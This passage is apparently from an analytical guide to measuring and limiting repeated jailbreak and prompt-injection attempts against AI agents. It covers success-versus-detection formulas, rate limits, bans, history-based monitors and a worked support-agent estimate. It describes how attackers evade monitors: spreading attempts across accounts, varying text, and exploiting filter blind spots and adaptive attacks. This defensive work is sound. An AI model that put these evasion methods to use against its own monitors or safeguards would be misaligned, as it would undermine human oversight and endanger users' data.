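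Suppose the target allows ten attempts. An unprepared attacker with a 0.5% chance per attempt succeeds at least once 4.9% of the time. An attacker who arrives with a text that has a 50% chance per attempt succeeds at least once 99.9% of the time, and would still succeed half of the time if the cap were one attempt. A tester who wants to know how much a cap helps should therefore measure it with finished attacks, such as the one that succeeded 81% of the time in CAISI's experiment.

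Services slow offline guessing by storing passwords with a deliberately slow scrambling method, so each guess takes more computation. The price of using a model similarly slows an attacker's practice, but discounts for repeated text weaken this effect. Anthropic charges much less for input it has recently processed and stored, and doesn't count that input towards the token limit. If 80% of the input comes from this store, a customer with a limit of two million tokens a minute can process ten million. An attacker who keeps the same long conversation and changes only the last message would benefit from both the discount and the higher effective limit.

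### Planted text has no account to lock

An attacker who plants instructions in a web page never logs in to the agent. As *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out, the attacker only needs to place content where the agent will find it. Each time a victim's agent reads the text is one attempt, so k is the total number of reads. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who controls a weather service and has to wait until somebody asks an agent about the weather.

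An attacker facing a rate limit can wait, because instructions on a web page can stay there for a year. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 and found 9,676 pages with instructions aimed at AI systems. Most instructions came from site owners, and many tried to disrupt automated readers rather than steal anything. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained such instructions. Ten reads a day add up to 3,650 attempts in a year.

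Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of these texts, each in four formats. Small open models followed the planted instructions 4.2% of the time, and closed models such as GPT followed them 0.6% of the time (five of 800 runs). At 0.6%, a page read 3,650 times would produce about 22 successes on average. Many pages might produce none, because the five successes may have come from only one or two texts. The test covered only summaries, not agents that can send email or spend money.

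A deployer who estimates k needs to know whether p applies to each run of the agent or to each time it reads the planted text. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) separates the two. In one test, GPT-4o-mini reached the text in 18 of 20 runs and obeyed it in 12, so the attack's success rate was 60% per run and 67% per reading. A Claude Haiku model never obeyed the text, but it reached it in only 11 of 20 runs, so only those 11 runs tested its resistance. Both models are old, but the distinction still applies. If k already counts only readings, multiplying p by the chance of reaching the text would count that chance twice.

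### Limits on sources, sessions and actions

Since account limits don't stop planted text, a deployer can limit what the agent reads and does. A per-source limit might let the agent read three messages a day from each unknown sender. Attackers get around this by using more senders or sites. Khodayari and colleagues found one template on 1,018 hosts, which a per-site limit would treat as 1,018 separate sources. A per-site limit also works badly on job boards and marketplaces, where one site carries text from thousands of unrelated people.

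A per-session limit usually caps the number of steps or tool calls. This reduces how many pages the agent reads and how much damage it can do after a successful attack, but the first hostile page may be enough to compromise it. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, which placed the attack in the first tool result, the attack succeeded in 12 of 20 runs with a limit of three and in 13 of 20 with a limit of seven.

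Session limits work better against attacks that need many steps. In *Isolated but Exposed*, the attacker extracts an agent's memory through repeated tool calls, so a limit restricts how much leaks, and the error from reaching it may expose the attack. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) tested caps against attacks that waste the victim's computing budget. The caps limited the waste, but the attack still succeeded on most models by using as much of the allowance as possible. A cap that is too low also stops legitimate work, so *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) sets a separate budget for each kind of work, based on records of harmless runs.

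Limits on sensitive actions reduce the damage from an attack more than its likelihood. If an agent may make one payment a day to a new recipient, the first successful attack still results in a payment, but the second has to wait. A limit of zero prevents these payments entirely. A less strict option is for the agent to ask the user to approve each payment, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, since retired, did for high-impact actions. But retries can wear down the user too. NIST warns that attackers may send approval requests until someone accepts one to make them stop, and recommends limiting the number of requests. If a user has a 2% chance of wrongly approving each request, the chance of approving at least one of 50 is 64%.

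### Saved answers and fixed seeds

A deployer could make agents more like passwords by ensuring that an input that fails once fails every time. One way is to save the answer to each input and return it whenever the same input arrives again. Anthropic's discount for stored inputs doesn't do this, because the model still generates a new answer. Another way is to fix the random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws. The deployer also has to remove the rounding differences caused by server load, because they can make identical inputs produce different answers.

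Either method stops an attacker from gaining anything by resending the same text. If p is 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 identical attempts succeeds is 1% instead of 63%. But changing a single character gives the attacker a new draw. If the changes leave the average success rate at 1%, 100 variants still have a 63% chance of at least one success. The random letter changes that Hughes and colleagues used would easily get round this defence.

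Fixed seeds also make successful attacks repeatable. An attacker who finds a working text on an identical copy with the same seed knows that it will work on the target, just as an offline guesser who finds a password knows that it will work. A deployer can prevent this by computing the seed from the input and a secret key, so that attackers can't learn the target's draws by practicing on a copy. Neither method helps much against planted text, because each user's request and files differ, so the complete input is almost never the same.

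### The cost to legitimate users

Honest users retry too, and more often with agents than with passwords. According to *Pushing on String*, someone who has forgotten a password is unlikely to try more than about a dozen different guesses. An agent can fail at an ordinary job many times, and when it succeeds, the satisfied user comes back with another job. Suppose an agent completes a certain job on half of its attempts. With a cap of ten attempts, 0.1% of users would never get the job done, and an attacker with a p of 0.5% would succeed 4.9% of the time. Lowering the cap to three would reduce the attacker's chance to 1.5% but leave 12.5% of users without a result.

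Attackers can also use up a limit on purpose. If an assistant reads only 20 emails a day from strangers, someone can send 20 worthless ones and block a new customer's message. *Pushing on String* suggests that limits triggered by new addresses should not apply to addresses the user has logged in from before, though wrong guesses from those known addresses should still be limited. An email agent could keep a separate allowance for known contacts, but an attacker who takes over a contact's account could use that allowance too.

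The deployer should also count runs of the agent rather than requests. OpenAI's official software automatically resends some requests when the service is busy, so a cap on requests could lock out a user who asked for something only once.

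## Detecting failed attempts

A cap on attempts that ignores their content has to be high enough for ordinary users, who also retry. Detection can stop an attacker much sooner, because a failed attack often leaves evidence, such as a blocked request or an email full of instructions to an AI system. The attacker then has to succeed before the defender detects a failed attempt.

### A race between success and detection

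Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. When an attempt fails, the deployer notices with probability d and immediately ends the attacker's access. Let W be the chance that the attacker succeeds before losing access. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) it fails unnoticed, which leaves the attacker with the same chance W as at the start. So

W = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)W

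and solving for W gives

W = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If p is 1% and d is 5%, W is 17%, which is the attacker's maximum chance of success however many attempts they are willing to make. Without detection, the attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, and a higher chance with further attempts.

If the attacker can make at most k attempts, attempt j takes place only if the first j − 1 all failed unnoticed, which has probability [(1 − p)(1 − d)]^(j−1). Multiplying by p and adding up the first k terms gives

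W within k attempts = W × (1 − [(1 − p)(1 − d)]^k)

In the example, the risk of compromise is 7.7% over ten attempts, compared with 9.6% without detection. Over 100 attempts it is 16.8%, which is almost the limit for unlimited attempts, because the attacker either succeeds or is detected after 17 attempts on average.

| p | d = 1% | d = 5% | d = 20% | d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
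| 1% | 50.3% | 16.8% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 91.7% | 69.0% | 35.7% | 18.2% |

The attacker's odds, W/(1 − W), equal p divided by (1 − p)d. When p is small, the odds are close to p/d, so W depends mainly on the ratio of p to d. For example, W is about 17% when p is 1% and d is 5%, and also when p is 0.1% and d is 0.5%. An agent with a lower p can still be riskier if failed attempts against it are detected less often. An agent with a p of 0.1% and no detection has a 63% chance of being compromised within 1,000 attempts. For an agent with a p of 1% and a d of 20%, the chance never exceeds 4.8%, and it is lower than the first agent's from the 50th attempt on.

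Detecting failures can't stop the first attempt, so W is never lower than p. Like a hard cap on attempts, detection therefore does little against an attacker who arrives with a finished attack text.

A tester can estimate W without estimating p and d separately. An unnoticed failure puts the attacker back where they started, so W depends on how often successes occur relative to noticed failures. If a fixed number of attempts in one scenario produces s successes and g noticed failures, the estimate of W is s/(s + g). This helps most when no attack succeeds. Suppose 1,000 attempts produce no successes and 50 noticed failures. If failures went undetected, these results would be consistent with a 95% chance of compromise within another 1,000 attempts. With detection, the upper 95% bound on W is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%, however many attempts the attacker makes.

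Blocking an attempt doesn't stop the attacker from trying again unless it also ends their access. Suppose a filter blocks a random 5% of attempts before the agent acts, and each of the rest has a 1% chance of succeeding. Blocking alone lowers the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts from 63.4% to 61.5%. If the first block also ends the attacker's access, the chance drops to 16%. Testers should therefore measure the per-attempt success rate, p, with the filter running, and find out what happens to the attacker after a block.

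In a hijacking attack there may be no account to close, but the deployer can block the sender or the web page. Suppose 10,000 agents read a hostile page one after another. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding (p), and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of being noticed (d). If the deployer blocks the page for every agent after the first noticed failure, the chance that any agent is compromised falls from near certainty to 2.0%. Blocking it only for the agent that was attacked would not protect the others.

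### More flags and more identities

Few deployers would end access after a single suspicious event. A flag is a noticed failure that counts against the attacker, and a lockout rule might allow several. If the attacker loses access at flag number L, each flag before the last restarts the race with the same odds. The attacker fails only by losing all L races, so

chance of success = 1 − (1 − W)^L

With a W of 17%, this is 42% for L = 3 and 84% for L = 10.

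An attacker with m identities can collect L flags on each, so Lm replaces L in the formula. Ten identities with one flag each give the same 84% risk as one identity with ten flags. To bring the risk back to 17%, the deployer would have to raise d from 5% to 54%. This assumes that flags on one identity don't make the deployer suspect the others. If the deployer can link the identities and count their flags toward a single limit, the formula goes back to L.

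There is no equally short formula for a rule that limits both attempts and flags, but a spreadsheet can work it out step by step. Let F(k, L) be the chance of success with k attempts and L flags left. Then

F(k, L) = p + (1 − p) × [d × F(k − 1, L − 1) + (1 − d) × F(k − 1, L)]

where F is zero if k or L is zero. With the same p and d, a limit of three flags and 20 attempts gives 17.9%, while the limit of 20 attempts alone gives 18.2%. The flag rule adds almost nothing there, because few attackers collect three flags in 20 attempts. The same calculation works if p and d change from one attempt to the next, as they do when the attacker learns.

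### Scenarios and blind spots

When p differs between scenarios, the tester has to compute W for each scenario and then average the results. In the earlier example, p is 30% in a tenth of scenarios and 0.1% in the rest. If d is 5%, W is 90% in the weak scenarios and 2.0% in the strong ones, for an average of 10.7%. Putting the average p of 3.1% into the formula instead gives 39%, which is too high because, as before, W is concave in p.

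Averaging d causes the opposite error, because W is convex in d. A filter may be good at recognising familiar attacks and poor at recognising new ones. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two such gaps in a commercial filter made by the security company Sangfor, one for familiar harmful requests in an unfamiliar form and the other for new kinds of harmful request in ordinary language. Suppose d is 10% for half the attackers and zero for the other half, whose technique the filter doesn't recognise. The average d is still 5%, but if p is 1%, the average chance of success within 100 attempts is 36% instead of 17%.

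Misses can also repeat within a single attack. The race model treats each failure as a fresh chance of detection, but a filter may give the same result every time it checks the same text. Suppose it always flags 5% of texts and never flags the rest. An attacker who picks one text and sends it up to 100 times then has a 60% chance of success, almost as high as with no detection. Software faults have the same effect, because a filter that isn't running misses everything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes filters for Anthropic's models, reports that infrastructure bugs found during testing could create effective jailbreaks.

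Testers can check for repeated misses by keeping the order of attempts in each sequence. If each failure has a 5% chance of being flagged (d = 5%) and the flags are independent, 36% of sequences with 20 failures should contain no flag. If 80% of them contain no flag, detection has a blind spot that the average d doesn't show.

Many failures also leave no visible trace. An agent that reads a hostile email and carries on with its job may produce an ordinary transcript. If only one failure in ten leaves a trace, and the monitor catches half of those, d is 5%. The tester therefore needs to measure d as the share of all failures that led to a flag, including those in which the agent ignored the attack, rather than use the monitor's detection rate on obvious attacks.

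### When the response comes late

A person may have to review a flag before anyone ends the attacker's access. If the attacker can make D more attempts in the meantime, they fail only by losing the race and then failing D more times:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − W)(1 − p)^D

With a W of 17% and a p of 1%, ten extra attempts raise the risk to 25% and 50 raise it to 50%.

How much a delay raises the risk depends on how fast the attacker retries. A program that makes one attempt a minute gets 240 more in a four-hour delay, which raises the risk to 93%. With a rate limit of ten attempts a day, the program gets only one or two more in the same time, and the risk is about 18%. A rate limit alone mostly postpones compromise, but combined with detection it can prevent compromise by giving reviewers time to act.

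Delay matters just as much for a page that many agents read. In the earlier example with 10,000 readers, suppose the visits are spread evenly over a day and blocking the page takes an hour. About 417 more agents read the page after the first flag, and the delay raises the chance of at least one compromise from 2.0% to 35%.

### Detection after a successful attack

Detecting an attack after it has succeeded doesn't change W, but it can limit the damage, so the chance of detection needs its own estimate. If an attacker must take 20 more steps to steal a company's files, and the monitor has a 5% chance of noticing each one, the attacker finishes unnoticed 36% of the time. If the attacker needs only one emailed security code, there may be no later steps to stop.

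Users cannot be relied on to notice attacks, since many of those that Dziemian and colleagues collected left no sign in the agent's reply. Automated monitors have done better against some long attacks. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using agents for cyberattacks. When the attacker split the work into steps within one conversation, an ordinary monitor caught the attack, on average, while the attacker was still gaining access. But when the attacker spread the steps over separate accounts, the agents could carry out essentially the whole attack before being detected. The paper also measures how many harmful steps came before detection, because a count of detected attacks does not distinguish early detection from late.

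### Legitimate users who lose access

A stricter rule also stops more legitimate users. Consider an assistant with 100,000 users, of whom 100 are attackers. For the attackers, p is 1% and d is 5%, and they continue until they succeed or lose access. Each legitimate user runs the agent 50 times a month, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of those runs. The last two columns show how many legitimate users lose access in a month. The first of these assumes that all legitimate users are equally likely to be flagged, and the second assumes that all the false alarms fall on 1% of them, whose runs each have a 10% chance of being flagged.

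| Flags that end access | Attackers who succeed | Legitimate users, false alarms spread evenly | Legitimate users, false alarms concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 4,900 | 990 |
| 2 | 31 | 120 | 970 |
| 3 | 42 | 2 | 890 |

If users lose access after one flag and false alarms are spread evenly among them, about 98% of those who lose access are legitimate, even though the monitor is right about 99.9% of legitimate users' runs. Waiting for a third flag removes nearly all of these mistakes but lets two and a half times as many attackers succeed. Waiting helps much less if the false alarms are concentrated, for example among security staff whose normal work resembles an attack. These users will keep being flagged, so a deployer has to identify them in advance or review their flags by hand.

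Some filters produce false alarms by design. Anthropic sets the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions trigger these and related filters. If the rate were 5% for everyone and a single trigger ended access, a user would have a 64% chance of losing access within 20 sessions.

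A deployer can choose a milder response, such as Fable 5's fallback to an older model. In its own apps, Anthropic tells the user which model answered. A milder response lets both legitimate users and attackers continue. In the race model, it doesn't end the race unless the provider also counts the flags and eventually acts on them.

### Evidence from sequences of queries

A monitor that sees a whole series of attempts can notice patterns that aren't visible in any single attempt, so in the race model d rises as the attack goes on. Suppose p is 1%, and d is 1% after the first failure, 2% after the second, and so on. The attacker's chance of success is then 11%, compared with 50% if d stays at 1%.

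*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors that judge a user's history. A simple version read only the user's most recent queries and missed attacks diluted with harmless ones. A better version kept up to 30 of the most suspicious queries from the whole history and showed them to a language model. Accuracy here is the chance that a monitor ranks a harmful case above a harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, accuracy rose from 71% to 86%, while a smaller, specially trained model improved only from 76% to 79%. Dilution still raised the false-alarm rate considerably. The method also assumes that the provider can trace all the queries to one user.

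The 2026 monitor from Brown and colleagues does not rely on that assumption, because it groups similar conversations from different accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores each conversation. When suspicious evidence builds up in a group, a language model reads the worst examples together and decides whether they belong to an attack. In simulated traffic with 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, the new monitor caught 66% of attacks and the best ordinary monitor caught 55%, with each refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations. With only ten times as many harmless conversations, the new monitor caught 81% to 87%, so it performed worse when attacks were rarer. Real services may have far more harmless traffic than either simulation.

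Even a 1.47% refusal rate is too high for automatic bans. If refusals were independent, a legitimate user with 50 conversations a month would have a 52% chance of at least one refusal. Such a monitor is better suited to refusing a single request or choosing cases for review.

Brown and colleagues designed the monitor for attacks split into many harmless-looking parts, but it also caught repeated jailbreaks. Over two months, six testers with full knowledge of the monitor made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user identities. They tended to reuse variants of the same attack after changing identity, which gave the monitor several related examples to compare. The monitor became more likely to raise a flag as related activity in other sessions increased. Within one conversation, the chance of a flag rose early and then levelled off. Changing identity therefore helps an attacker less when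 the monitor links attempts by content.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tests retries more directly. Two automated attacks tried to get 35 harmful requests past a filter, learning only whether each query got through. They succeeded for 77% and 80% of the requests when the filter judged each query separately. The researchers then added a monitor, based on the one from Brown and colleagues, that grouped similar queries. Once a group reached five queries, a second model checked it for an attack. If it found one, the monitor blocked every later query that joined the group. The success rates fell to 0% and 9%.

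These results are encouraging against attackers who don't know about the defence. But zero successes in 35 requests are consistent with a true success rate of up to 8.2%, and attacks adapted to the monitor succeeded up to 100% of the time. A d measured with ordinary attacks is therefore an optimistic estimate when the attacker knows how the monitor works. The researchers also counted an attack as successful if the filter let the request through, and didn't test the model's answers.

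Coordinated accounts are harder still to find when each behaves normally. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies this problem for attackers who copy a model. Each attacking account sends only as many queries as a typical user, so any evidence lies in the pattern across accounts. To be useful by the paper's standard, a test must raise a false alarm in at most 1% of weeks without an attack, or about once every two years, and the provider must set the alarm threshold from past weeks. A real provider could not choose a threshold with knowledge of the weeks under test, though doing so can show how well a monitor ranks attacks.

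Bans can make long automated searches more expensive. One of the two attacks that Sabolić and colleagues used comes from *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), where developing one jailbreak took 660,000 queries. The paper acknowledges that many real systems would ban an attacker for the flags these queries raise. If one query in 10,000 led to a ban, the attacker would lose about 66 accounts during the search. Whether that would deter an attacker depends on how much it costs to open each account under a new identity.

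### Updating the filter after an observed attack

A better filter can stop a technique for everyone who uses it, whereas a ban stops only one identity. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one successful jailbreak from each of six families, had a language model write up to 1,000 similar ones per family, and retrained a filter on them. Attacks of the same kinds then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and altered versions less than 1/15 as often. Retraining without the generated examples left an average success rate of 12%, compared with about 1.3% when they were included.

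The models in that experiment are now old. Its examples were attacks that had already worked, so the method cannot protect the first victim. Peng and colleagues expect it to be most useful when a single failure does little harm and the developer finds new attacks quickly. Suppose an update cuts p from 1% to a fifteenth of that. The chance of a successful attack within 100 attempts is then 15% if the update arrives after ten attempts and 41% if it arrives after 50. The update may have no effect on an attacker who switches to an unrelated technique.

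Later systems have automated more of this work. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) needed only two rounds of updates to reach its best performance against some jailbreaks based on fixed templates, but more for others. At Sangfor, Ming and colleagues put a self-updating filter into production in April 2026. It adapted to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, while the manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours. In two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over, though staff still had to confirm each threat and supply at least 30 examples.

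Retraining a filter within 16 hours is fast, but it is still a slow way to stop an attack already under way. A program that makes one attempt a minute could make 960 attempts in that time and 1,440 in 24 hours. If p is 0.1%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 62% after 16 hours and 76% after 24. Such updates mainly protect against later attackers, so the deployer still needs a faster way to stop the current one.

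Updating a filter also changes its false-alarm rate. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained filter now blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic says the model may still give some information in the remaining cases, though not enough to help an attacker.

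Even when a defense blocks 99% of attempts, the risk depends on whether the attacker can retry after a block. If every unblocked attempt succeeds, an attacker who can keep trying has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, compared with 1% if the first block ends their access.

### Keeping records long enough to see a pattern

Counting flags requires storing only a number for each account, but recognising variants of one attack requires some record of the text. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as a reason for keeping prompts and answers from the company's most capable models, including Fable 5, for 30 days, and mentions attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. The policy took effect on June 9, 2026, and applied to business customers who had previously arranged for Anthropic to keep no data. Consumer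 services already stored these conversations. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but approved reviewers can examine flagged ones. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

A 30-day record can reveal a burst of retries, but only part of a campaign that lasts for months. The provider may also recognise the pattern only after an attempt has succeeded.

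Many companies objected to the policy, especially those in regulated industries. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes a reversal less than three months after launch, though the change was narrower than the headline suggests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Automated monitors examine a rolling window of traffic and send flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the fall of 2026, and eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 without data retention until it is ready. With this system, the delay between a flag and a response depends on the customer's staff.

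OpenAI is trying to avoid retention altogether. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the company was testing a system called Private Safety Processing with early customers. The system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. To estimate how much either company's system reduces the risk from retries, a deployer would need to know that system's d for a series of related attempts, its false-alarm rate and its response time.

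## A worked estimate for one deployment

A company plans to use an AI agent to read customers' support tickets and draft replies for its staff. The agent can look up customer records and send email. Anyone with a customer account can open a ticket, so an attacker can plant instructions in one and hope the agent follows them. Each such ticket the agent processes is one attempt. The company and all its figures are invented.

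Testers make 50 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. Before the test, they sort the scenarios into three groups by what the attacker wants the agent to do.

| Attacker's goal | Scenarios | Successes / attempts | Scenarios with a success | p used below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a harmless email to a stranger | 10 | 50 / 500 | 10 | 10% |
| Send out one customer's record | 30 | 15 / 1,500 | 12 | 1% |
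| Send out the whole customer database | 60 | 0 / 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

The testers have to choose the groups before they see the results. In 18 of the 30 record scenarios, all 50 attempts failed, which is about as many as expected if p is 1%. If the testers had sorted by result, they would have counted those 18 as safe along with the database scenarios, and their forecast for 100 attempts would have been 21%. That forecast is too low, because attacks had already succeeded in 22 of the 100 scenarios within 50 attempts.

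The estimates also assume that p is the same for every scenario in a group. The counts support this for the record scenarios, where the 15 successes were spread across 12 different scenarios. If all 15 had come from two scenarios, the group would add about 2 percentage points, instead of 19, to the average risk at 100 attempts.

### The risk from one attacker

The last column averages over all 100 scenarios, so it describes an attacker who picks one at random and sticks with it. In the lower rows, a monitor flags 5% of failed attempts (d = 5%), and the first flag ends the account's access.

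| Situation | Email | Record | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 10% | 1.0% | 0 | 1.3% |
| 100 attempts, no defence | over 99.99% | 63% | 0 | 29% |
| Cap of 10 attempts | 65% | 9.6% | 0 | 9.4% |
| Up to 100 attempts, ban on first flag | 69% | 17% | 0 | 12% |
| Cap of 10 and ban on first flag | 55% | 7.7% | 0 | 7.8% |
| Ban on first flag, five accounts with up to 100 attempts each | 99.7% | 60% | 0 | 28% |

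On the first attempt, most of the risk comes from the email scenarios. By the hundredth attempt, the email scenarios contribute their maximum of 10 points, and the record scenarios contribute 19.

The cap of ten attempts cuts the record scenarios' contribution from 19 points to 2.9. It cuts the email scenarios' contribution only from 10 points to 6.5, because ten attempts are usually enough to succeed in those scenarios. The ban reduces risk slightly less than the cap, mainly because it allows about 17 attempts on average in the record scenarios. In the email scenarios, the attacker usually succeeds before the monitor detects anything.

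Five accounts give the attacker five chances to beat the monitor, which raises the risk to 28%, still below the 40% for 500 attempts with no ban. The 28% estimate assumes that a ban on one account doesn't expose the other four. Extra accounts also weaken the cap, since five accounts with ten attempts each allow 50 attempts in total, for a risk of 22%.

The test stopped at 50 attempts per scenario, so the 29% for 100 attempts is a forecast. The interval from Singh and Singh, which requires no assumption about how p varies between scenarios, runs from about 14% to 53% for the same number of attempts.

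### What 3,000 failures leave open

The zero for the database scenarios is the weakest entry in the first table. With no success in 3,000 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the average p in that group is 0.1%. If p were 0.1% in all 60 scenarios, the undefended risk would rise by 6 points to 35% at 100 attempts, and by 38 points, from 40% to 78%, at 1,000 attempts.

For a given average p, the risk is highest when every scenario has the same p. If one database scenario had a p of 6% and the other 59 were immune, the average would still be 0.1%, but the group could never add more than one point.

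To show that the group adds less than 5 points at 1,000 attempts, the testers would need about 34,000 attempts without a success, or about 570 in each database scenario. The ban makes this question much less urgent, because with d at 5%, a p of 0.1% adds 1.2 points, however many attempts the attacker is willing to make on one account. But this assumes that d is also 5% in the database scenarios, and a monitor that works well on stolen records may not work on a bulk export.

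### Which input moves the answer most

The next table starts from the 12% risk with a ban on the first flag and changes one input at a time. The ranges for p are 95% bounds from the test counts. The other ranges are guesses about the monitor and the attackers.

| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| p in the database scenarios | 0 | 0 to 0.1% | 12% to 13% |
| p in the record scenarios | 1% | 0.6% to 1.5% | 10% to 14% |
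| p in the email scenarios | 10% | 8% to 12.5% | 11% to 12% |
| Detection probability, d | 5% | 20% to 1% | 5% to 22% |
| Strength of the attack | as tested | up to five times the tested p | 12% to 25% |
| Accounts per attacker | 1 | 1 to 5 | 12% to 28% |
| Share of attackers who want the email | 10% | 10% to 50% | 12% to 37% |

The attackers' choice of goal affects the estimate most, and more test runs won't reveal it. Chance variation in the test matters least. Milletarì and Kundu make the general point that extra attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The company can replace the equal weights with its own estimate of what attackers want, perhaps from past incidents, and recalculate. It should also use a wide range for attack strength, because CAISI's tailored attacks succeeded about seven times as often as the best stock attack.

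Two checks that take little effort would reduce the remaining uncertainty. The first is to read the 15 transcripts in which the agent supposedly sent out a customer's record. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a grader with a 1% false-positive rate would mark about 39.5% of goals as achieved within 50 attempts, even if no attempt succeeded. That would be about 12 of the 30 scenarios, and the testers saw 12. The clean result in the database scenarios doesn't rule out false positives here, because the grader uses a different check there. If all 15 successes were false positives, the undefended risk at 100 attempts would fall from 29% to 10%.

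The second check measures d. The test has already produced 4,935 failed attempts, so the company can run its monitor over those transcripts without running the agent again. If the monitor flags 247 of them, d is 5.0%, with 95% bounds of about 4.5% and 5.5%, and the risk with a ban is between 11% and 13%. The uncertainty is wider than these ranges if the monitor tends to give the same result for every copy of a text, or if the attacker knows how the monitor works.

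An assumed input can determine the result. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated an agent protected by marked-up input and a detector. Single attacks succeeded 7% of the time, and campaigns of up to 25 adaptive attempts always succeeded. The second figure depends on the assumption that such defences weaken as attempts accumulate, but the paper's detector results for the larger of its two real models contradicted that assumption.

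If the company does pay for more runs, it should use them where the results could change a decision. The open-source tool optstop, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. Here, most new attempts would go to the database scenarios if the company cannot ban attackers.

### A year of attackers

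Suppose 20 attackers try in a year, each acting independently with a randomly chosen scenario. The expected number who succeed is 20 times the average risk, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − average risk)^20.

| Rule | Expected successful attackers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts, no defence | 5.8 | 99.9% |
| Cap of 10 | 1.9 | 86% |
| Ban on first flag | 2.4 | 92% |
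| Cap of 10 and ban on first flag | 1.6 | 80% |
| Ban on first flag, five accounts each | 5.6 | 99.9% |

The company's 92% yearly risk of at least one compromise is much higher than the 12% average risk per attacker. To keep the yearly risk below 10%, it would need to cut the average risk per attacker to about 0.5%. Limiting retries can't achieve this here, because the first attempt alone carries a 1.3% risk, and 20 attackers making one attempt each would have a 23% chance of at least one success. The company has to lower p, for instance by requiring staff to approve email to outside addresses.

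The number of attackers is hard to know in advance, but the company can roughly check its estimate against the number of bans. If p and d are right, about 88% of attackers end up banned, so 20 attackers should produce 17 or 18 bans of real attackers in a year. If reviewers confirm 60 such bans, the company has underestimated either the number of attackers or the number of accounts they use.

The 92% chance of at least one success also assumes that the attackers succeed or fail independently. Some attacks carry over between scenarios, as CAISI notes, so one published text could help all 20 attackers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that such a text appears and raises every attacker's success rate to 90%, and that the rate is otherwise 7.8%. Each attacker's average chance of success is still 12%, and the chance of at least one success falls from 92% to 81%. But the chance that ten or more succeed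 rises from about 1 in 29,000 to 1 in 20.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* has the most fully worked published calculation of this kind. It concerns novices who want an AI assistant's help to cause large-scale harm. An "attempt" is a project of more than two weeks. The yearly risk is the expected number of attempts multiplied by the average chance of success and the expected damage per success. The chance of success depends on how long a person is willing to work, and safeguards lower it by using up that time.

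Its treatment of bans would suit an agent test. Banning the testers' accounts would interrupt their search for weaknesses, so the developer leaves the accounts open, tells the testers when they would have been banned, and adds a time penalty. The size of the penalty depends on how long a separate team takes to get a new account. The support-agent company could do the same to estimate how many accounts an attacker could obtain.

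The safety case also assumes that attempts are independent. In its simulation of a universal jailbreak, risk exceeds the developer's limit three months after the release, so a promise to respond within one month is fast enough. The paper concedes that the argument is difficult to make where a few requests can do significant harm. This is often true of hijacking, since a hijacked agent can leak a company's database in a single run.

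### Weighting by harm

The estimate so far counts a stolen database the same as a harmless email. CAISI warned against this when it published its five hijacking tasks. Stealing a large amount of user data had a low success rate, but CAISI argued that its far greater consequences still made it worth taking seriously. Running a malicious script had both a high success rate and serious consequences.

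The next table assigns an invented loss to each goal and uses the risk with a ban on the first flag. The third column shows each group's contribution to the average risk.

| Attacker's goal | Loss per success | Contribution to average risk | Expected loss per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless email | $100 | 6.9% | $7 |
| One customer's record | $5,000 | 5.0% | $252 |
| Whole database, if p is 0 | $1,000,000 | 0 | $0 |
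| Whole database, if p is 0.1% | $1,000,000 | 1.2% | $11,700 |

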